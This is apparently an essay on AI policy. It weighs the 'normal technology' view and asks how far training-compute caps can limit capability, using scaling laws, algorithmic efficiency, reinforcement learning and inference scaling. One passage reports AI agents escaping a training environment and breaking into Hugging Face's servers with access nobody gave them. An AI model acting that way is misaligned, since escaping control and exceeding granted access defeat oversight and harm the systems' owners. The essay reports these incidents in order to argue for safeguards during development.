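They also expect organisations to be slow to give AI important decisions. One reason is that systems often fail outside the laboratory. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool had seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help to a doctor who has not yet noticed the sepsis. Another reason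 is that even useful technologies spread slowly. Factories took nearly 40 years to benefit much from electric power, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work.

Narayanan and Kapoor would counter misuse by building resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Laboratories that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, which makes a biological attack harder whether or not the attacker used AI. Hospitals and power companies can test and repair their computer systems. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that automated tools have long been much better than people at finding certain software flaws. Although anyone could download these tools, they helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. A limit on AI development, by comparison, is a single barrier, with no other protection behind it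 if someone finds a much cheaper way to train a model.

Resilience and limits sometimes require opposite policies, as Narayanan and Kapoor admit. Publishing a model's parameters lets many more defenders use it and prevents a few companies from controlling it. But if the model turned out to be uncontrollable, nobody could recall the copies. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to encourage open models therefore depends on whether they are right that superintelligence is not close.

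Resilience also takes time, and governments have not used the time they had. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government has a poor record on resilience. Resilience requires money, legislation and cooperation between many agencies, while a president can restrict a few companies with one order. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. This is a reason to combine resilience with slower AI development, since a hospital that needs two years to secure its computers is safer if new methods of attack arrive later.

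### How well the normal view has survived 2026

The economic part of the theory has held up best. By 2026 AI had not produced mass unemployment or unusual growth in the United States. Narayanan observed in September that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers and deliver new software only moderately faster. He expects the same in other professions, because people will keep the parts of their work that are hard to describe as separate tasks.

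Slow adoption offers little protection against attackers, though, because a criminal does not have to reorganise a company before using a new model. Amodei says Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding weaknesses in software, "scrambled" cybersecurity around the world. Kapoor and Narayanan would reply that defenders have adapted to such shocks before. They admit that earlier transitions were painful and many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now.

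OpenAI's runaway agents are harder to reconcile with the theory. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI's risks arise mainly in deployment, when people put a system to work. They predicted that a badly behaved system would fail at unimportant jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. But the agent that escaped in September 2026 was still in a training environment, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July used access that nobody had given them. Better monitoring of the kind they recommend might have stopped both incidents. Still, the incidents show that a system can cause harm before any customer uses it, so safeguards have to start during development.

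*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, argues more generally that AI's effects may not stay gradual just because they are gradual at first. The essay says Narayanan and Kapoor may still be right about policy, because slowing down could leave the West's defences behind its adversaries' weapons. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, argues that so many well-informed people take the prospect of superintelligence seriously that nobody can dismiss it as the talk of charlatans. Their opinions are a good reason to prepare for superintelligence, but weaker evidence that it will arrive soon.

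Newport (2026) goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he writes that nobody knows how to build superintelligence and that making language models larger will not be nearly enough. He regards recursive self-improvement as an old science-fiction idea that lets companies avoid technical questions. METR's estimate that AI has helped to double the pace of progress at Anthropic suggests that part of this process is already happening, although faster research need not lead to superintelligence. If Newport is right, a ban on superintelligence alone would do almost no harm, because it would forbid something nobody can make. The American bill's pause at 10^25 operations would do much more harm, because it would stop useful models in order to prevent one that nobody can build.

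Narayanan takes self-improvement more seriously. In his July lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that his framework applies "unless and until" some break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement, makes AI's future effects very different. In September he wrote that people can keep control of AI as long as they remain involved at enough points in the process, but that this could fail with full self-improvement. He still expects no intelligence explosion, but he now considers a closed loop of AI building AI a more important and practical target for regulation than compute thresholds or superintelligence. His view of what a law should restrict is therefore close to Casar's proposal for a narrow ban and Amodei's speed limit.

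## How closely training compute determines what a model can do

A compute cap limits capability only if a model trained with less compute is less capable. The original scaling laws covered only how well a model predicts text. Amodei assumes a strong link between compute and broader capability when he writes that AI's scaling laws predict "an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities with increasing computing power". Test scores also rise with compute, though less regularly than text prediction improves, and nobody has found a dependable way to tell how much compute a model needs to acquire a particular ability.

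### The first scaling laws

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained many transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models, on text from web pages. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. The researchers also varied the network's shape, the length of text it could read at once and the number of examples in each training step. Two of them, Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei, now help run Anthropic.

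The loss followed power laws, which means that multiplying the size of a model by a given factor always cut the loss by the same proportion. Doubling the number of parameters lowered it by about 5%, provided there was enough text to train on. A tenfold increase in compute, divided sensibly between model size and training time, lowered it by about 11%, and this trend held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. Changing the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent. This was encouraging for regulators, because someone who knew little about a model's design could still predict its loss from the amount of compute.

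Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times as much compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded that model size and text should each grow by about 3.2 times instead. They had trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They attributed the difference partly to the earlier team's use of one training schedule for every run, which distorted comparisons between short and long runs.

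"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" describes a test of whether a smaller model trained on more text could outperform a larger one that used the same compute. The researchers trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an existing model. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and had learned from 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters and learned from more than four times as much text. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, and by more than 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. An inspector who knew only how much compute each model had used could not have told which was more capable.

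### What a hundredfold increase in compute buys

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss, L, of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

The constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know which word a writer will choose next. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from the limited amount of text. The sum of these two terms is the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove.

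Chinchilla had 7 × 10^10 parameters and was trained on 1.4 × 10^12 tokens. Its limited size adds 0.083 to the loss and its limited training text adds 0.163, so the reducible loss is about 0.25. Training a model ten times as large on ten times as much text takes 100 times the compute, because compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The size term then falls to 0.038 and the text term to 0.086, which leaves a reducible loss of about 0.12. A hundredfold increase in compute therefore removes about half of the reducible loss, and a tenfold increase removes about 30%.

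The total loss changes much less, from 1.94 to 1.81, and perplexity falls from 6.9 to 6.1. That is a small improvement for a hundred times the compute, and the next hundredfold increase would bring an even smaller one.

The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from one of the original graphs and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and that rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the predictions worse. Their version is:

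L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

With these constants, the reducible loss in the example falls from 0.157 to 0.069. The two versions give different values for the reducible loss, but in both a hundredfold increase in compute removes roughly half of it. The corrected fit also explains the mismatch between the original constants, which implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, and Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues had trained with 20. The new constants give about 20.

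Both versions may be inaccurate for the largest models. The largest budget in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments with compute fixed in advance was 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and the bigger model in the example uses about 20,000 times that. They also noticed that the best achievable loss departed slightly from a power law as models grew. The constants also depend on the methods and text of their time. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. A formula with fixed constants could match that only if compute had also suddenly grown much faster.

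### From loss to test scores

Loss is an indirect measure of what a model can do. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. Researchers who want to connect compute with abilities therefore compare compute with scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

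A benchmark score usually follows an S-shaped curve as compute increases. It stays near the level of random guessing while the questions are too hard, climbs through a middle range, and levels off once the model answers most of them correctly. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured the slope of this curve on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. After adjusting for developer and release period, they found that ten times as much training compute added 0.79 to the log-odds of a right answer (the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). A model that scored 50% would then score about 69%, and about 83% after another tenfold increase. A model that started at 10% would reach only 20% after the first increase.

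The flat beginning of the curve can be misleading. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes small training runs, between 6 × 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP, scored on eleven benchmarks. Scores on eight of them rose clearly with compute. But on WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, the models still scored only 50.8% at the largest budget, when guessing would give 50%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, scores went down. The paper drops both tests because neither could distinguish a better model from a worse one at that scale. The leading models of 2025 would probably get nearly every WinoGrande question right, although extrapolating from these runs would have suggested that more compute doesn't help.

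For a regulator, the best score that a given amount of compute allows matters more than the average. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates this upper boundary for six benchmarks, after post-training as well as pretraining. The boundary rises with the logarithm of compute and then levels off. On four of the benchmarks it stayed fairly stable over time, so newer models did not score much better than the best older ones with the same pretraining compute. It was less stable on the other two. This is some of the best evidence for a cap, though it covers only existing tests.

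### Combining many tests into one index

Any single benchmark stops being informative once the best models can answer nearly everything in it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because many models had taken several of the same tests, a computer could work out every capability and difficulty together. The original GPT-4 comes out at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

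Ho and colleagues then asked how capability rises with training compute when nothing else changes, which is exactly what someone designing a cap needs to know. They looked at three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each of which consists of models of different sizes built with the same methods. Within a family, capability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

capability = k × ln(FLOP) + b

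The average value of k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units. At that rate, a developer still using GPT-4's methods would need roughly 500 times GPT-4's compute to match GPT-5. This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only twelve models and k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across the families. That range puts the multiple anywhere from about 200 to about 6,000.

A single capability index also hides differences between kinds of work. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's models did better on a programming benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that used images. The index is still a good guide to performance on most benchmarks. Epoch AI, which publishes a regularly updated version, reports a median correlation of 0.90 between the index and individual benchmarks, with a low of 0.46. Some of that correlation is automatic, since Epoch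 AI calculates the index from the same benchmarks.

Whether 0.39 units is a lot depends on the scale. Ho and colleagues found that their index predicts METR's time horizons fairly well, with each additional unit multiplying the horizon by about 40. A tenfold increase in compute would then make the horizon about four times as long. In the Chinchilla example, the same increase removes about 30% of the reducible loss, but less than 4% of the total loss. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does, so none of them can show whether progress is exponential or slowing down. Amodei's "exponential increase" fits the time horizon reasonably well, as long as developers keep multiplying their compute, but it does not fit the loss.

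### How much models differ at equal compute

Mertens and colleagues studied 809 models and found that training compute explains only 32% of the variation in MMLU-Pro scores across all of them, and 45% among those from the major developers. Much of the remaining variation comes from differences between companies and between models made by the same company.

Models from the same company differ surprisingly widely in how much performance they get from their compute. Mertens and colleagues ranked the major developers' models on this measure, after allowing for the company and the period. Models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th. With the slope given above, that difference means two models trained with the same compute could score 65% and 35%. On a set of difficult mathematics problems the difference was 186-fold, perhaps because some developers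 had trained their models especially for mathematics.

Compute mattered far more at the frontier, where it accounted for 80–90% of the best models' performance. The best models' training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, enough by itself to raise a score from about 5% to 50%. Growth that large outweighs even a 41-fold difference in efficiency. Over a shorter period, or under a cap that stopped compute from growing, differences in efficiency would determine much more of the ranking.

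These figures are least complete for the most capable models, which matter most to a regulator. Mertens and colleagues counted only pretraining compute, and the best model in their data is GPT-4.5, which does not reason at length before it answers. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, warns that similar trends leave out many of the top models, including OpenAI's o1, because nobody outside the companies has a good estimate of their compute. Outside estimates can also be badly wrong. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect and a co-author of the 2020 scaling laws, revealed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He said people had often overestimated the figure.

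Some of the scatter comes from how models are tested. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) shows that the same model scores higher when testers let it use more compute to answer. With the amount of compute testers usually allow, tests miss a meaningful part of a model's ability on difficult mathematics and hacking tasks, but much less of it on medical questions and software engineering.

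### Why particular abilities are hard to predict

A regulator worried about a specific ability, such as designing a pathogen, needs to know how much compute produces it. Average scores across many tests do not show this, because they can rise steadily with compute while individual abilities appear suddenly. Researchers have argued about these "emergent" abilities since 2022.

Some of the suddenness comes from how researchers score the tests. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) recounts a 2023 argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that apparent jumps may be artefacts of the measure. Suppose a test asks for a ten-digit number and gives credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will produce the whole number about once in 1,000 attempts. At 80% per digit it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds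 60% of the time. The underlying skill improves gradually, but a graph of correct answers would stay near zero and then rise steeply. If this were the whole explanation, researchers could predict abilities by using measures that give partial credit.

Training compute does not seem to fully determine what a model can do. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size that differed only in their random starting point. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. At the smaller sizes, some runs learned to do this and others never did, although they had used the same compute. At each of the two largest sizes, all ten runs succeeded. Larger models also learned the task earlier on average, but the timing still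 varied between runs.

Baherwani and colleagues measured the probability that a model gave to the right answer, a gradual measure of the kind Schaeffer and colleagues recommend. It stayed close to zero for much of the training, then jumped when certain attention heads, the parts of a network that pick out which earlier tokens to use, stopped weighting all tokens equally. One head began to attend to the preceding token and another to the place to copy from, and the model needed both. When the researchers transplanted the new attention patterns into a copy of the model saved just before the jump, most of the ability appeared there too. So at least for these simple tasks, the model itself changed suddenly, and the jump was not only a result of how it was scored. The models were thousands of times smaller than today's best, and nobody has done the same experiment with complex abilities in a frontier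 model, where ten identical runs would be extremely expensive.

Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 an explanation for why the loss falls smoothly even if abilities arrive in jumps. They suggested that a network learns a huge number of separate skills, starting with the ones it needs most often, and that the jumps blur together in the average. Learning a rare skill can then barely change the loss. A skill that lowers the loss by 3 on a single token in 100,000 would lower the average loss by 0.00003, while the hundredfold increase in the earlier example lowered it by 0.12. A skill that matters greatly to a criminal may be rare in ordinary text, so a developer who watches only the loss could easily miss it.

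Some abilities depend on how people use a model as much as on its size. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models improved sharply at adding large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step. This ability can't be tied to a particular amount of training compute, because the same model could fail or succeed depending on the prompt.

Some evidence suggests that researchers can learn to predict sudden jumps in ability. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes a warning sign that appears during training, on average about 84% of the way to the point when the ability appears. The forecasting rule was fixed before testing. On two kinds of training run that were not used to develop it, the ability appeared within the predicted interval in 10 out of 10 cases and 9 out of 10. If the method works for large models, a developer could stop a run before a dangerous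 ability appears. But someone has to monitor the run, and the method does not help a legislator who must set a limit on the number of operations beforehand.

### What a cap would guarantee if methods stood still

The slope that Ho and colleagues estimated implies that, if methods stopped improving, a cap of 10^25 FLOP would lower the capability of the earlier example model, which takes 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, by about 0.15 units. The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year in their data, so that loss equals about three months of progress at that rate. A cap of 10^24 FLOP, which Miotti proposed in 2023, would lower the capability that a developer who now uses 10^26 FLOP could reach by about 0.77 units, or roughly 17 months of progress.

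These losses are smaller than the reductions in compute might suggest, because capability depends on the logarithm of compute. A cap would have a greater effect later, when developers could no longer gain another 0.39 units from each tenfold increase in compute. The best general capability would then level off near what the best existing methods can achieve with the permitted compute. Most developers are well below that level, so they could continue to catch up. A developer who copied a very efficient method could match a rival's inefficient run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP with about 10^24.

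A cap on training compute could not guarantee that no model would have a particular ability. If each run just below the cap had a 10% chance of producing a model with that ability, 20 runs would have an 88% chance of producing at least one. A regulator would need to set the cap well below the compute at which the ability first appeared, and could not be sure how far below was enough. No one could choose a cap that stops just short of superintelligence either, because no scaling law relates the number of operations used in training to how a model compares with people.

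The safest cap would be one that many models have already reached, because people have had time to find out what such models can do. But even old models could add large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step, which shows that users may discover new abilities in a model long after training.

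## How better methods and more compute after training weaken a cap

Methods keep improving, so a cap fixed at one number of operations permits more capable models every year. Developers can also get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer or by running thousands of copies. The computer scientist Sara Hooker raised this kind of objection in July 2024, when the first American and European rules based on compute were still new. She wrote that the relationship between compute and risk was "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that fixed thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) recounts.

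Supporters of thresholds had already conceded part of this. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) described thresholds as one tool among many and suggested combining them with capability tests or user counts. These additions help a threshold because they can identify a dangerous model that used little compute, but they help a cap less, since a cap is meant to keep developers from building such a model at all.

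### How fast the same compute buys more

If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, then after t years

effective compute = actual compute × g^t

The gains come from better training data as well as better algorithms, so Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the usual term, "algorithmic progress", a bit of a misnomer.

Ho and colleagues estimated g from the capability index described in the previous section. Their formula is capability = k × ln(FLOP) + b, where b stands for the quality of a developer's methods. With k fixed at 0.168, they found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

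That figure is very uncertain, mainly because k is uncertain. Ho and colleagues measured k using three families of LLaMA models, which imply yearly gains of four, five and twenty times. The full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. They distrust the twentyfold result but had no strong reason to exclude it. For the models that used compute most efficiently, whether or not these were the most capable, they found a gain of about nine times a year. This number may be more relevant to a cap, since developers who cannot use more operations have a strong incentive to adopt the most efficient methods.

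Other ways of measuring give different answers. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed for a given pretraining loss fell about threefold a year. This estimate is lower partly because pretraining loss leaves out gains from post-training. At the other extreme, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* measures how quickly later developers match a capability that others have already reached. A reader objected that the result depends on models that are easy to match with less compute, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods.

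Suppose a government caps training runs at 10^26 FLOP. The table shows how much actual compute would match a run at the cap three years later, and how often the government would have to halve the cap to hold capability constant.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP that buy what 10^26 bought three years earlier | The cap must halve every |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | never |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | 7.6 months |
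| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^23 | 4.6 months |
| 9 times | 1.4 × 10^23 | 3.8 months |
| 50 times | 8 × 10^20 | 2.1 months |

At six times a year, the cap would have to fall by about 14% every month. After three years, it would have dropped from 10^26 FLOP to about 4.6 × 10^23, less than the 5.9 × 10^23 used to train Chinchilla, the 2022 model described in the previous section. A 70-day run at the original cap takes about 42,000 H100s, while one at the lower cap takes about 190, which many universities and small companies could rent.

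A legislature could write a falling cap into law, but it would have to guess the rate. If it lowered the cap sixfold a year and the true gain was threefold a year, after three years the cap would be one-eighth of what it needed to be. If the true gain was ninefold, the cap would be more than three times too high.

The weakening looks smaller when measured in units of capability. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is 0.3 units a year from better methods alone at fixed compute, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5, while the actual frontier rose by 0.55 units a year. On that estimate, a cap that froze training compute would have stopped a little less than half of the progress. Over three years, models under the cap would still gain about 0.9 units, not much less than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

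We can use the same numbers to estimate how long a stricter cap would delay a developer. A developer forced down from 10^26 FLOP to Miotti's 10^24 would need about two and a half years of improvements in methods to regain the lost capability. The developer in the worked example, forced down from 2.4 × 10^25 to 10^25, would need six months.

The rate could also be rising, because AI now does some of the research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses the assessment of Anthropic that found progress there running about twice as fast as before. Anthropic has said it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration by AI, and Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it already has. If methods that used to improve sixfold in a year did so in six months, the yearly gain would be 36-fold, and after three years 2 × 10^21 FLOP would achieve what took 10^26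 at the start. METR measured overall capability, though, so part of the speed-up may have come from extra compute, and nobody knows whether the faster pace will last.

### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Kaplan, whose scaling laws did much to convince the industry that compute mattered, published figures from inside Anthropic on 4 December. According to 机器之心, he explained that most of the year's Claude models could stay below 10^26 FLOP because algorithms had improved so fast in recent years that they accounted for most of the growth in what models can do. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even with no restriction on the speed of its internal research.

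Better methods matter for existing law because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to decide which models count as frontier models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has argued for lowering the threshold to 10^25. If methods improve sixfold each year, that tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of improvement.

Kaplan's account seems to conflict with Mertens and colleagues' finding that compute explained 80–90% of the best models' performance. They differ partly because Mertens and colleagues' data end in March 2025 and count only pretraining compute, while Kaplan had figures for the models of 2026. The effects of better methods and more compute are also hard to separate. If a new method works well only in large training runs, the improvement depends on both, and an analyst could credit either.

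In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covers only "most" Claude models, so the largest ones may have used more. He guessed that the first version of Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If this year's methods are three times as efficient, a developer would still need about 10^26 FLOP to reproduce it. Nesov's numbers are guesses, but his reasoning is sound. A cap can still restrict the most capable models even if many good models fit below it.

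Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need huge amounts of it to run experiments, generate training data and do reinforcement learning.

### Does finding better methods take more compute?

Kaplan's last point suggests a defense of a cap. If researchers need large amounts of compute to discover better methods, a limit on compute also slows the progress that weakens the cap.

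In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, one expert says companies are "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments" to find the best training recipes. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic considers such experiments essential before a company commits to a long and expensive pretraining run. xAI may have gotten this wrong with Grok 4. It pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet the result was not markedly better than smaller rivals, and some observers suspect that it lacked the rivals' improvements in method.

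But a cap on single training runs would leave most of these experiments legal, and a company that could no longer use its chips for a bigger model might run more experiments instead. This part of the reply is therefore a better argument for limiting all compute used for capabilities research, as Dean and Larsen propose, than for capping single runs.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where past efficiency gains came from. An earlier estimate was that language models had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers replaced the newer components of a small modern transformer with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. They also compared the transformer with an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced. All the changes together made the small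 model only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Even with generous allowances for improvements they had not tested, such as better data, the total gain stayed below 100-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained both kinds of network at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute, from about eightfold in the smallest comparison to 29-fold at a lower loss. Extending the trend gave an advantage of about 77-fold for the training runs of 2017, and 352-fold for an early form of transformer at the compute budgets of 2023. Switching from Kaplan and colleagues' recipe for dividing compute between model size and training text to Hoffmann and colleagues' recipe also gives larger gains in larger runs. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. They conclude that limits on compute, including legal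 ones, may substantially slow the improvement of methods.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the idea in a simple model. Economists usually assume that capability equals the quality of methods, A, times training compute, T. An extreme version of Gundlach and colleagues' finding would be

capability = min(A, T) × T

If T is 10 and A is 4, capability is 40. Better methods that raise A to 10 bring capability to 100, but raising A further to 50 adds nothing until somebody uses more compute. If capability worked this way, better methods would eventually stop weakening a cap.

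The real world is probably much less favourable to a cap. The transformer was far more efficient than the LSTM even at 2017 scales, so a cap set that year would not have stopped most developers from switching to it. A cap of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP would also allow every method that works at those scales, and would block only the extra gains from training at larger ones.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers another explanation of the pattern. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing and looked for such methods. Under a cap, they would look for methods that work within it. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found that some improvements help small models, while others help only as compute grows. It concludes that hardware restrictions are unlikely to halt the first kind but could considerably affect the second, which has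 often brought the biggest gains.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, tried to work out how much the effect matters today. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks whether AI could rapidly improve itself while the number of chips stays fixed. The question is close to the one about a cap, since training compute is constant in both cases. He illustrates his answer with invented numbers:

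1. A company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026.
2. With the methods of 2025, it would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model. The new methods therefore look 3.3 times as efficient.
3. The company now tries the 2026 methods with only 10^25 FLOP. The old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, so at constant compute the gain is 2.5-fold.

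At these rates, erosion that would have taken three years would take about four under a cap. Davidson thinks the true effect is small because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute does not grow much in that time. Only the companies can run the experiment in the third step, and he asks them to publish the results.

There is fairly good evidence that some important past improvements depended on scale, and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reaches the same judgment. There is only weak evidence that a cap would now slow the erosion substantially. Gundlach and colleagues' largest transformer had 29 million parameters, about one seven-thousandth of the active parameters in the worked example, and the 352-fold figure comes from extending a trend far beyond their experiments. Their study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement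 learning. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000-fold estimate, had looked for a similar effect and found it negligible. However, it relied on data from published models, where better methods and bigger budgets arrive together, and controlled experiments separate the two more reliably.

Gundlach and colleagues also expose a problem with writing effective compute into law, an idea that *Training Compute Thresholds* considered highly promising. Efficiency gains depend on the method used for comparison. In a series of ever larger transformers that use mixture of experts, a technique in which each token passes through only part of the network, measured efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs. It does not grow relative to ordinary transformers, because the mixture-of-experts models are always twice as efficient. A legal limit on effective compute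 would have to name the comparison method, and companies would have good reason to argue about the choice.

### Reinforcement learning

The clearest examples of progress without better pretraining come from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, between 0.902 and 0.904. 机器之心 reports that they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 shared one pretraining loss and scored 130, 133 and 140.5. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, so comparisons between the companies are less reliable than those within each.

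Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's pretraining improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all its progress in that time came from post-training and the move to models that reason before they answer. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best models began in April 2024 to improve almost twice as fast, around the time leading companies turned to these methods.

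Kaplan fears that limiting pretraining alone would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning. A cap could close this loophole by counting every operation in training, including those used to generate the model's attempts while it learns. But this may not change much in practice. Anthropic's figure of less than 10^26 FLOP already includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN points out, and some of the models that figure covers advanced the frontier.

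Small additions are harder to control. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining. For the model in the worked example, that is less than 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Anyone who had downloaded the model could add this much training, and if a rule counted the original run and the later training separately, both would be legal.

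### Longer reasoning

Extra compute at the time of use can partly replace compute in training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, cites research suggesting that ten times as much inference often improves performance as much as three to ten times as much pretraining. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, turns this into a rule of thumb that counts in powers of ten:

effective powers of ten = powers of ten in pretraining + 0.7 × powers of ten in extra inference

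If each tenfold increase in inference compute improves performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. A training cap of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP would forbid the larger model but permit the smaller one, even though they perform alike.

The rule does not hold everywhere. Extra reasoning helps most with long tasks and with problems that have checkable answers, such as proofs and programs. Many techniques also stop benefiting from more inference beyond a certain point, though researchers have been raising that limit. Ord points out that OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

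The computing power it needs limits this route too. The model in the worked example needs about one second on one H100 to write a thousand-token answer. With 10,000 times as much reasoning, a single answer takes almost three hours. That is trivial for someone with one important question, such as how to break into a particular computer system, but providing a million such answers a day would take about 116,000 H100s. Longer reasoning therefore weakens a cap most when a few answers can do great harm.

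Regulators could try to include inference in the limit, but Ord thinks this would be difficult because they would have to regulate how people use a model, which can change from one question to the next. He considers a compromise in which the rules cover every model above 10^26 FLOP, and also any model above perhaps 10^24 whose developers have trained it to benefit from long reasoning. He worries that this would be more complicated and leave fewer clear lines. Most leading models now reason at length, so the lower threshold would in effect become the main one. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds growing agreement among researchers that limits on training compute are useful for initial screening but need to be combined with separate rules for inference.

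### Learning from a stronger model

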